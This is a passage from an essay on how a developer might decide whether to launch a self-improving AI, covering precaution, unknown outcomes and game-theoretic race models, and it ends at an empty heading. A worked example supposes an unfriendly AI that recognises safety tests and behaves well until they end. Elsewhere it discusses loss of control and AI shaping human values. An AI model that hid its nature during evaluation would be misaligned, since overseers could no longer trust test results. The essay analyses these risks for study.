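One general argument for waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces it to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when a chooser may learn more later and some acts are irreversible, the reversible ones have extra value because they keep options open. The argument seems to fit a launch closely, but waiting is partly irreversible too, since people who die during the ten years can't benefit from a later successful launch. Sunstein points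 out that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes the losses from delay hard to calculate.

Counting future people makes a larger difference. Suppose that, unless a launch goes wrong, people not yet born will live a total of 10,000 years for every person alive today. That adds 10,000 to every outcome except disaster. At a disaster chance of 10%, launching at once is worth 10,260 and waiting at least 10,994, and the gap widens as the chance rises, so all four rules favour waiting. Launching at once would be better only if the disaster chance were below about 3%, which is outside the range.

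So a developer can reach a firm answer without assigning any probabilities, but only by making other assumptions, in this case that safety work might succeed, that future lives count, and that those lives are fairly secure without a launch. Someone who expects a friendly AI to secure a far larger future, and who doubts that ten years of work would achieve anything, could still have reason to launch at once.

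### The precautionary principle

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this principle seems to favour holding back from launch.

Sunstein objects in *Precautions & nature* that the precautionary principle is incoherent in its strongest forms. A rule against every step that creates a risk of harm would forbid both launching and holding back, since holding back has risks too. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a post addressed to the institute where Yudkowsky worked, raises the same difficulty about AI. If most civilisations are too cautious, they may develop so slowly that a natural disaster destroys them first. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the critics' full argument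 as a dilemma. Weak versions of the principle are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and strong versions forbid the precautions they recommend.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the incoherence by limiting the principle to cases where maximin is sensible. His example is a choice between two gambles. In one, a person either gets $100 or gets shot; in the other, the person gets either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any probabilities, most people would take the second. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner sets four conditions:

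- Information about the probabilities is missing or very unreliable.
- The chooser cares little for gains above the minimum that the cautious act guarantees.
- The other acts have outcomes that the chooser cannot accept.
- The threats are realistic, a requirement on which all scholars of the principle seem to agree, according to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster.

The hardest condition for a launch to meet is that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. People with 40 years left would probably care about gaining another 1,360. Sunstein also warns that maximin is a poor guide when it would rule out possible "miracles". The condition is easier to meet for someone who counts the 10,000 years of future lives, since the same gain then adds only about 14% to what is already safe. But holding back must also guarantee the minimum, which it can't do if a rival may launch. Steel objects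 more generally that Gardiner's conditions make the choice so easy that rules which usually conflict with maximin agree with it. Gardiner's version therefore gives little help with hard trade-offs.

In Steel's more elaborate version, the weak form of the precautionary principle rules out any way of deciding that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A specific version of the principle then sets out a type of harm, a standard of evidence for it, and the precaution to take when that standard is met. The version used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it (consistency), and among the precautions that pass this test, the least costly is preferred (efficiency).

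One version of the principle forbids any act that could conceivably lead to human extinction. It forbids a launch but also a permanent ban, because humanity might die out in a war or pandemic that a friendly AI would have prevented. Steel would reject this version as inconsistent and raise the standard of evidence until the conflict disappeared. The new standard might require a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the act itself leads to extinction. If a launch meets that standard and a ten-year pause does not, the principle can consistently recommend the pause, and efficiency favours the pause over a permanent ban, which has greater downsides.

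Steel also appeals to history, where he finds many cases in which governments responded too late to a danger and few in which they were clearly too cautious. The measures said to be excessive were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. A long pause in AI development would cause far greater losses than a label, and it might be hard to reverse if investors left.

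Steel's answer to the charge of incoherence works as long as extinction is the only harm that counts. But he calls climate change potentially catastrophic because many millions of people could be severely harmed. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If a friendly AI could save a good share of them, a ten-year pause might be catastrophic by the same standard, and the principle would again forbid both the launch and the pause. Neil Manson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that Steel does not make clear what "catastrophic" means and offers no way to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. A developer could restore consistency by counting only extinction as catastrophic, but that assumes from the start that the deaths during a pause cannot outweigh the risk of a launch.

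## The view that the outcomes cannot be listed in advance

Maximin, minimax regret and other rules that don't need a single probability for each outcome still need a complete table of the possible outcomes of each choice. Someone who can't say what might follow a launch can't identify the worst outcome or calculate regret. If nobody can complete the table, the launch question is not well-posed, and better estimates or decision rules won't help.

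### Vinge's horizon

The classic argument for this view comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run "what ifs" in their heads. He thought minds that ran them much faster still would bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans. He based this partly on the experience of science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully. They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now kept finding it within a few decades.

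Vinge distinguished a mind that is only faster than a human one from a different kind of mind. People can reason about a faster mind by imagining what they would do with more time, but this doesn't work for a different kind of mind, just as a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would probably not produce any human insight. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed a faster mind, and that the different kind was a better guide.

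Even so, Vinge described several possible outcomes, including human extinction, human-like minds kept as components of larger machines, and kind treatment of people who chose to stay as they were. A mouse can learn where a farmer's grain and traps are without understanding the farmer's plans. Vinge's argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that any list of outcomes will be incomplete and that nobody can tell how much is missing. That is still a serious problem because, as Dominitz and Manski point out, decision theory deals with "known unknowns" and not with "unknown unknowns".

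### Small worlds and large ones

Savage thought his theorem about expected utility applied only in a small world, and said it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside one. He explained this limit with two proverbs. People can always follow "Look before you leap" in a small world, but in a large world they have to follow "Cross that bridge when you come to it" for some choices, because they cannot work through them in advance. The economist Ken Binmore used the distinction in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007) to argue that a general account of rational choice has to go beyond Bayesian decision theory.

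*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives an example of each. A manufacturer who wants to pack 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible can use geometry to find the best can and be sure that no other design uses less. An aircraft maker can't be sure that its flight control system is the best possible, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

The size of the world matters because Savage's conditions require only that a chooser's preferences be consistent. To reach probabilities worth using, the chooser has to imagine each course the evidence might take, ask what they would believe at the end of it, and adjust these beliefs until they are consistent. After that, updating on new evidence is routine calculation. But if something happens that the chooser never imagined, their probabilities don't cover it. Nobody blames Newton for failing to consider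 that speeds close to that of light don't simply add. A launch looks like a large world almost by definition, since developers want a self-improving AI largely because it would think of things that people haven't.

### Missing states and missing probabilities

An example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* shows the difference between ambiguity and unawareness. In Australia in the 1920s, a conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and considers releasing a moth that may eat it. If she has no good grounds for assigning a probability to the moth eating the cactus, she faces ambiguity. She has still listed both possibilities, so she can use a range of probabilities or a rule such as maximin. If it has never occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants instead, she is unaware of a state. Widening the range of probabilities for the two states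 she has listed won't add the missing one.

The real moth did eradicate the cactus, though some other animals Australians brought in to control pests did great damage. Steele and Stefánsson count both lapses of attention and missing concepts as limited awareness. A colleague or a checklist could have reminded the conservationist about native plants, but no checklist would have helped the early industrialists, who had no idea of a global greenhouse effect. A developer can reduce lapses of attention by consulting widely before a launch, but Vinge's argument is about concepts that nobody has yet.

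### A row for "something else"

An obvious repair is to add a catch-all outcome, defined only as none of those already listed. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed such a theory in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014). In their framework, each state assigns an outcome to every available act. With two acts, launching and waiting, and two outcomes, good and ruinous, there are 2² = 4 states. Adding the catch-all makes 3² = 9, and in five of them at least one act leads to an outcome the chooser can't describe.

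Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between an old medicine and a newly approved one that did better in trials. The patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to work and still take the old one, for fear of undiscovered side effects. From choices like this, they derive both a probability for the partly undescribed states and a utility for the unknown outcome. The utility is high if the person is excited about the unknown and low if they fear it.

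The choice to launch may depend entirely on that utility. Suppose a developer scores ruin as 0 and a good outcome as 1, and gives a launch a 70% chance of a good outcome, a 10% chance of ruin and a 20% chance of something else. If waiting is certain to be worth 0.85, launching is better only when the utility of "something else" is above 0.75. Two developers could agree about every outcome they can describe and still choose differently because one is more timid. The theory represents that difference accurately, but it gives neither of them a reason to change their mind. The utility also need not lie between 0 and 1. Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and an outcome worse than ruin would score below 0.

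### What to believe after a surprise

Another repair concerns how to revise probabilities after someone discovers a new possibility. Columbus could have listed drowning, turning back and reaching India among the outcomes of his voyage, but not finding an unknown continent. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the chooser should make room for a new state by lowering the probabilities of all the old ones without changing the ratios between them.

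Say a developer puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% and the chance of ruin at 20%. She then realises that an AI might keep everyone safe and comfortable but permanently prevent people from inventing anything. If she gives this a probability of 25%, the other two fall to 60% and 15%, and a good outcome is still four times as likely as ruin. The rule doesn't determine the 25%, or how much probability she should reserve for further surprises. In Karni and Vierø's later theory, a discovery can make the chooser feel either less ignorant or more ignorant. For example, mapping each new region left less of the Earth to explore, whereas discovering DNA's structure raised questions that nobody had thought to ask. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the rule to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

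In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson accept that keeping the ratios fixed is often sensible but deny that rationality always requires it. For example, someone who thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French has no reason to change that estimate on learning that the film could be a drama, a genre they hadn't considered. But a new possibility can also change what old evidence means.

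For example, a developer might start out thinking that a system is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, and that a friendly system would certainly pass her safety tests while an unfriendly one would pass 10% of the time. The system passes, so she now thinks it is ten times as likely to be friendly as unfriendly, which leaves a 9% chance that it is unfriendly. Then it occurs to her that an unfriendly system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If half of all unfriendly systems would do this and the rest would still pass 10% of the time, 55% of unfriendly systems would pass. The chance that hers is unfriendly then rises to 35%, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept it at 9%.

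Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani by splitting the process into two stages. The chooser first revises the set of possibilities, then extends their beliefs to cover it. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can give a rule for the second. de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that ordinary Bayesianism needs no amendment, because becoming aware of something refines possibilities the chooser already had, and catch-alls are less defective than people suppose.

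Before a launch, though, the developer mostly needs to know how to act when she expects surprises. Steele and Stefánsson are fairly optimistic about this, because people can learn which situations tend to produce surprises even if they can't foresee what they will become aware of. They defend a principle called awareness reflection, on which a person's present beliefs should match the average of the beliefs she expects to hold once she knows of more possibilities. A developer who expects ten more years of research to reveal more new dangers than new safeguards should therefore already be more worried. But she first has to form that expectation, and the history of weaker systems may be a poor guide.

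### Cluelessness about the long run

Unawareness is most troublesome for people who care about all the consequences of an act, however distant. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness about such consequences. In simple cluelessness, there is no more reason to expect a distant effect from one act than from the other, so it seems fair to ignore it. For example, helping a stranger across the road might change who meets whom and so which tyrants are born centuries later, but so might not helping. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to think that one act has better distant effects and real reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Pausing before a launch looks like a complex case. It gives safety researchers more time, but it might also let a less careful developer take the lead, or a government that would use the system to entrench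 itself.

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) turns this into a general argument addressed to impartial altruists, people who want the best total consequences for everyone at any time and place. The first premise is that, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, they need reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would find it better. The second is that they have no such reason if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, and the third is that everyone's understanding of the consequences across the whole future is too coarse. It follows that impartial altruism justifies no preference between any two acts, which would include launching and waiting.

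*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) sets out the method behind the last step. DiGiovanni calculates an act's expected value under every plausible way of assigning numerical values to the vaguely described outcomes. If neither of two acts has the higher expected value under all of them, no preference between the acts is justified. This resembles the maximality rule, but uses a set of valuations as well as a set of probabilities.

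A common reply is that there is no reason to expect the unknown effects to favour either option, so they should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new effect changes what a person should expect of the rest, so the effects would no longer balance exactly. Nate Soares objects that people always have to choose something. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't show that impartial reasons favour either option. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that unawareness is worse than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases people lack information and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are trading off.

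His first premise is probably the easiest to resist. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* grants that unknown possibilities may overturn anyone's conclusions, but recommends beginning with the reasons for and against a particular act rather than with the welfare of the whole universe. DiGiovanni himself allows that norms such as honesty and compassion survive his argument. Narrower aims also survive it. A developer with a person-affecting view has to list far fewer outcomes than one who is responsible for the next billion years. The impersonal view, which gives the future its enormous weight, also makes the future hardest to assess.

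### Choices that change what people value

Even with a complete list of outcomes, a decision-maker would need to value each one, and a launch might change what people value. Karni and Vierø assume that a person's ranking of gambles among familiar outcomes stays the same after a discovery. Vinge expected much greater change and thought the new era might be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate minds that change little and communicate slowly. A mind that grew for thousands of years might feel little sympathy for the person it had once been.

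Philosophers have studied the problem mainly in individual lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers someone who has the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but the person can't know beforehand what it is like, and becoming a vampire would change what the person wants. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this. She suggests that people might choose such an experience to discover who they would become, instead of trying to predict how much they would enjoy it.

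Edna Ullmann-Margalit had reached a similar conclusion in a 2006 essay on what she called big decisions. People make these choices knowing that they can't undo them and that they will be changed at the core, and they remain haunted by the option they turned down. A person may be perfectly rational by their own values both before and after such a choice. But no single set of preferences lasts through the change, so it is unclear which values should determine whether the choice was rational.

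The difficulty is easy to put in figures, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Whose values | Launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| People's values now | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| People's values after a launch | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The launch is a mistake by present values, but everyone will be glad of it afterwards. Expected utility can be calculated from either row, and decision theory doesn't determine which row to use. Later approval is also weak evidence that the launch was right if the AI caused that approval, because it could have done so by improving the world or by changing what people approve of.

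The argument carries over to a civilisation only in part. Someone thinking of having a child can watch other parents, whereas humanity has no other civilisation to watch, so its ignorance is deeper. But a civilisation doesn't change all at once the way a person may. Some people would probably keep their old values for a while, and they could compare the two eras and object. Civilisations also change their values without any launch, so a developer could not make present values last forever by waiting. Few people in 1750 held the views on slavery that almost everyone holds now, and after a wait of several decades, a largely different set of people would make the decision.

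Most importantly, extinction does not transform anyone's values, because it leaves nobody to see it differently. People can also judge that they would rather not all be killed without knowing what it is like to be dead. Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's arguments therefore cast doubt on how good a successful launch would be, but they do little to change how bad an unsuccessful one would be.

### When two outcomes are enough

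This suggests a reply to those who think the table can't be filled in. A die can come to rest in countless positions, but a gambler can sort them by the number on top alone. Similarly, a developer might sort all the possible consequences of a launch, including those nobody can imagine, into good and ruinous ones.

This simplification often works well. In the launch model for the impersonal view, waiting 38 years instead of 9.4 raises the chance of a good future from 81% to 95%, which makes the longer wait better as long as a good future is better than ruin. The developer doesn't have to know what people will do or care about in a good future, so the answer holds even if all those details lie beyond Vinge's horizon. Trusting an AI whose individual acts nobody can predict relies on a similar simplification.

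The comparison of the two waits, however, uses a table with only two outcomes, so it assumes that the choice affects the chance of a good future but not how good that future is. Enforcing a 38-year wait might require worldwide surveillance powers, and governments might never give those powers up. With ruin scored as 0, the longer wait is worse if the good futures that follow it are worth less than about 85% of those that follow the shorter one.

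An expected-utility calculation can also go wrong if one label covers some outcomes that are better than never launching and others that are worse. Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of a "good" future, defined as one in which humanity survives. If good futures are worth 1 and all others 0, launching has an expected utility of 0.8 and is better than never launching, which is worth 0.5. But if one in twenty of the "good" futures is a permanent tyranny worth −10, the expected utility of launching falls to 0.36, and never launching is better. The way outcomes are divided can also change their probabilities. In the safety tests described earlier, splitting "unfriendly" into two kinds of system nearly quadrupled its probability.

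DiGiovanni proposes that a model is too coarse if the comparison changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He is replying to Richard Ngo, who had objected that people face unawareness in quite simple decisions too, and presumably aren't clueless about those. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that the boundary between an understanding good enough to support a best guess and one that is too coarse remains unclear. There may be no exact line, but in the launch model the same table can be detailed enough for one question and too coarse for another. In a comparison of waits of 9.4 and 38 years, the good futures would have to differ in value by about 15% to reverse the result. In a comparison of 30 and 38 years, the chance of a good future rises only from 95.0% to 95.4%, so a difference of half a per cent would be enough. A model with two outcomes may therefore be adequate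 for choosing between a short wait and a long one, but not for choosing the year of launch.

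## The view that it is a contest between developers, not one agent's choice

The launch table used a fixed value for r, the chance that a rival is about to launch an unfriendly AI. Suppose instead that the rival has a system much like the developer's own, with the same 20% chance of being unfriendly, and is making the same calculation. If the rival waits, r is 0, and waiting is worth 0.99 to the developer against 0.80 for launching. If the rival launches, r is 20%, and launching is slightly better, at 0.80 against 0.79. Each will therefore do what it expects the other to do. More research on either system won't tell the developer whether the rival will wait or launch.

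Game theory's main tool for problems like this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party could gain by changing only its own choice. The example has two equilibria, and both developers prefer the one in which they wait. People who see the launch question as a contest think a calculation for a single developer leaves out most of the danger, which comes from how developers respond to each other.

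### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this contest mathematically. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners on safety when µ is small.

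A team gets a utility of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team builds the safe AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two balance when

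s = µ / (e × n)

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas for this case and two others give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the first row, the five teams each choose a safety level of 40%. Each still wins one race in five, as it would if every team were careful, so the added risk gives no team an advantage. It does lower each team's expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.08. Halving the enmity would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

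More surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then needs only enough speed to keep the runner-up from catching it, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With five teams and enmity at 1, the average lead is about a third of a point, so the winner's safety level is about a third. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of many teams is seldom weak. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

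Armstrong and colleagues suggest that hostile teams might do better to keep their capabilities secret, though they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. In their model, each team chooses a safety level once and never sees what the others chose. In that setting, knowing a rival's strength can tempt a team to take risks, but it can't help anyone enforce a bargain.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

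The usual argument for racing is that if "we" don't build the AI, "they" will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this argument, pointing out that it assumes the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a problem of trust, by contrast, each party prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only for fear that the other will.

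Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a problem of trust. They accept, for the sake of argument, that such an AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but this would also give a rival reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI that powerful would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. So a state should not want to build one if it can be confident that nobody else will.

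They illustrate this with scores in which each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. On these figures, holding back is better whenever the other state's chance of holding back is above one in nine, so even far from perfect inspections could be enough. The result depends on the score of 2, though. If racing alone were worth 11, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better by racing however much it trusted the other.

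The disagreement is therefore partly about what states want. Katzke and Futerman describe states that want to survive, not to dominate. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the AI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would not build the AI if a treaty brought the 20% below 10%, because it gains nothing from winning except safety from China. A state that wanted victory for its own sake might still break the treaty.

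Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let states want both. In their model, two states each choose to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which is faster but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Suppose the two are evenly matched and the faster one is very likely to win. Put catastrophe at 0 and a safe victory at 100, and ask where a state would place a safe defeat by its rival. By the model's formulas:

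- Below about 61, each state races whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since pausing together would give each the same chance of victory without the risk.
- Between 61 and 90, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 90, each pauses even if the other races.

A state could rate defeat as much better than extinction, well over halfway from extinction to victory, and still race. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty makes speed count for less and lowers the two boundaries to about 43 and 68. When one state has a large lead, it may pause while the state behind takes the risk. The 15% is an assumption based loosely on surveys of researchers. The model also assumes that each state chooses only once.

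RAND, an American policy institute, has published research on both kinds of game. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham, Kavner and Moon combine the two in one model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and allow for what states gain from AI along the way. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a race and finds that adding a shared existential risk that accumulates could create conditions for cooperation.

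### Races in which rivals can respond

Real developers choose repeatedly and can see some of what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed below that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

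In this model, the outcome depends on the hazard rate, which summarises how dangerous it is to race without end. In one example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate of 1 as its rival's rises, while safety research moves at half of top speed. If the hazard rate is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace in equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects. Above 1, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

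In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a moderately dangerous technology may produce a race where a very dangerous one would not. At moderate levels of danger, small advantages decide whether firms race. In one example with a hazard rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout, but that is enough to make it race. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about anyone else's losses would find it easier to hold back.

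They also find that secrecy makes cheating more tempting. A developer may have a much better model internally than the one it sells, and the longer it can hide that model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. The result in *Racing to the Precipice* is different because its teams choose only once, and news of a close race encourages them to cut corners. When developers can respond to each other, the same news lets each of them punish the other for cheating.

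When there are more firms, each again bears only part of the harm from its own haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

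These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that speed, but not whether labs face such competition. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no degree of competition reproduces the assumed race.

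Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if each published its discoveries immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish would reach foreign rivals too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of preemption, has two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so its results don't show what happens when one side invests more in safety than the other, which is the situation careful developers hope to create.

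### One mistaken launch among many

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, there is no danger if enmity is zero, because teams that don't care who wins have no reason to cut corners. But developers who want the same thing can still make mistakes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider people who care only about the common good and who can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best.

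If launching would be a mistake, and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this, there is a 41% chance that at least one launches (1 − 0.9⁵). With twenty developers, the chance rises to 88%. If they all rely on the same safety test, and so are all right or all wrong together, it stays at 10% however many developers there are.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, by which people in this position give weight to the group's judgement. For instance, if the five developers agreed to launch only when most of them thought it safe, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 41% to under 1%. Giving each developer a veto would reduce it to one in 100,000, but would also block 41% of safe launches.

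*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less, and a developer can make the same kind of correction. Suppose a developer initially thinks a launch is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and its own tests, which are right 90% of the time, indicate that the launch is safe. That result alone should make the developer 90% confident of safety. But if four others ran equally accurate tests on similar systems and held back because the results were bad, the odds are 729 to 1 that the launch is unsafe.

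*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* develops this point, presenting it as a clarification of the original argument. A developer that allows for what others' restraint reveals is already conforming to some extent. But this correction works less well for AI than the calculation suggests. A rival may be holding back because it has run out of money or has nothing ready to launch, and an outsider usually can't tell.

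A more basic objection is that society often benefits from people who act without permission. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not support their principle. In almost all of those historical cases, however, somebody could limit or repair any damage. The record therefore gives little reassurance about a launch that might kill everyone, but it is a reason not to extend the principle to every new piece of AI research.

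### "Someone else will build it"

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, says he has lost sleep over the risks of self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he gives three reasons for working on it anyway. He expects the benefits, such as curing all diseases, to outweigh the risks. He believes it is "inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI", so he thinks the best thing he can do is help make it safe. He also thinks self-improvement methods can find and repair flaws in AI systems.

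Only the claim of inevitability depends on what other people do. It is an argument about replaceability, because refusing to do the work saves nobody if someone else would do it anyway. This justifies a launch only if the replacement is likely enough and dangerous enough. Suppose a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one 25%. The careful developer reduces the risk by launching if the careless one is certain to launch otherwise, but adds to the risk if the chance of that launch is below 40%.

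Clune doesn't give a probability or any evidence for his claim that such an AI is "inevitable". Even if he is right that people will build one at some point, it doesn't follow that they will build it just as soon whatever any one person does, and a person who delays it makes a difference, for better or worse.

A new developer also affects those already racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ at 2, enmity at 1 and no information, four teams produce a 50% chance of disaster. A fifth team that behaves like the others raises it to 60%. If the fifth insists on complete safety and the others carry on as before, it wins only about one race in twenty, and the chance of disaster falls to about 48%. A well-intentioned entrant can therefore lower the risk slightly if it stays completely safe, though it will usually lose, and can raise the risk much more if it races like the others. The model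 leaves out the possibility that a careful team discovers safety methods and gives them to everyone, which is perhaps the best version of Clune's case.

The argument also tends to be self-fulfilling. If five developers each enter because they are sure the other four will, each is right about the others, even though all five might have stayed out together. The journalist Derek Thompson writes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) that a future species reading the developers' essays would think them "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. A company can probably replace one researcher within months. It is much less obvious that the industry could replace a leading company, so replaceability is a better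 excuse for an employee than for the person who decides on a launch.

### When rivals choose alike

Two schools of decision theory can disagree about what to do in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two developers choose in secret, with these payoffs for the one deciding:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 80 | 55 |
| Race | 85 | 60 |

Under causal decision theory, the developer counts only what its act brings about. The rival can't see the developer's choice and so won't be affected by it, which makes racing better by 5 points whether the rival races or pauses. Under evidential decision theory, the developer judges each act by what it should expect if it learned it had chosen that act. If the rival thinks in much the same way, a decision to pause is a sign that the rival is pausing too.

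If q is the chance that the rival makes the same choice, pausing has an expected value of 80q + 55(1 − q), and racing has 60q + 85(1 − q). Pausing is better when q is above 60%. At 90%, pausing is worth 77.5 and racing 62.5. Two developers who both reason evidentially and know they are this similar each get 80, while two who reason causally each get 60. A causal theorist replies that this only shows that some situations reward irrational people, because a developer who paused would have had 5 points more by racing, whichever choice the rival made.

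The developer has an evidential reason to pause only if the rival is at least 20 percentage points more likely to pause if the developer pauses than if the developer races. There is no such reason if the rival will almost certainly race, or almost certainly pause, whatever the developer does.

Leading developers resemble each other in some ways. They hire from the same small group of people and read the same research, and their chief executives have used nearly the same words about the danger. But they hold different positions in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which players could develop safely or take risks to move faster. How often they took risks depended on whether they were behind and on what their opponent did. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, not advance predictions, and the risk in the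 game fell only on the player who took it. If the pattern holds for companies, a leader's decision to pause is weak evidence of what a rival several months behind will do.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with leading language models as players. The models tended towards extreme policies, while people's choices varied more. Evidential reasoning might therefore suit two copies of one AI better than two boards of directors.

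For most real decisions, the two theories are closer than they appear in the table. If the developer announces a pause and the rival responds, the pause caused that response, so causal decision theory counts it too. The theories still disagree about choices that rivals can't observe, such as how hard to push an internal project.

In 2010 a contributor to an online forum took this reasoning much further, arguing that an unfriendly AI might give up a little of its world to the aims of a friendly AI that people could have built but didn't. It would do this because it expected that the friendly AI, if built instead, would have done the same. On this argument, humanity should prefer an unfriendly AI to a catastrophe that leaves no AI at all. But the contributor thought that any real reduction in the chance of a friendly AI would outweigh the benefit, and he later said he was less sure of the argument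 and could see no way to use it.

### What developers did in 2026

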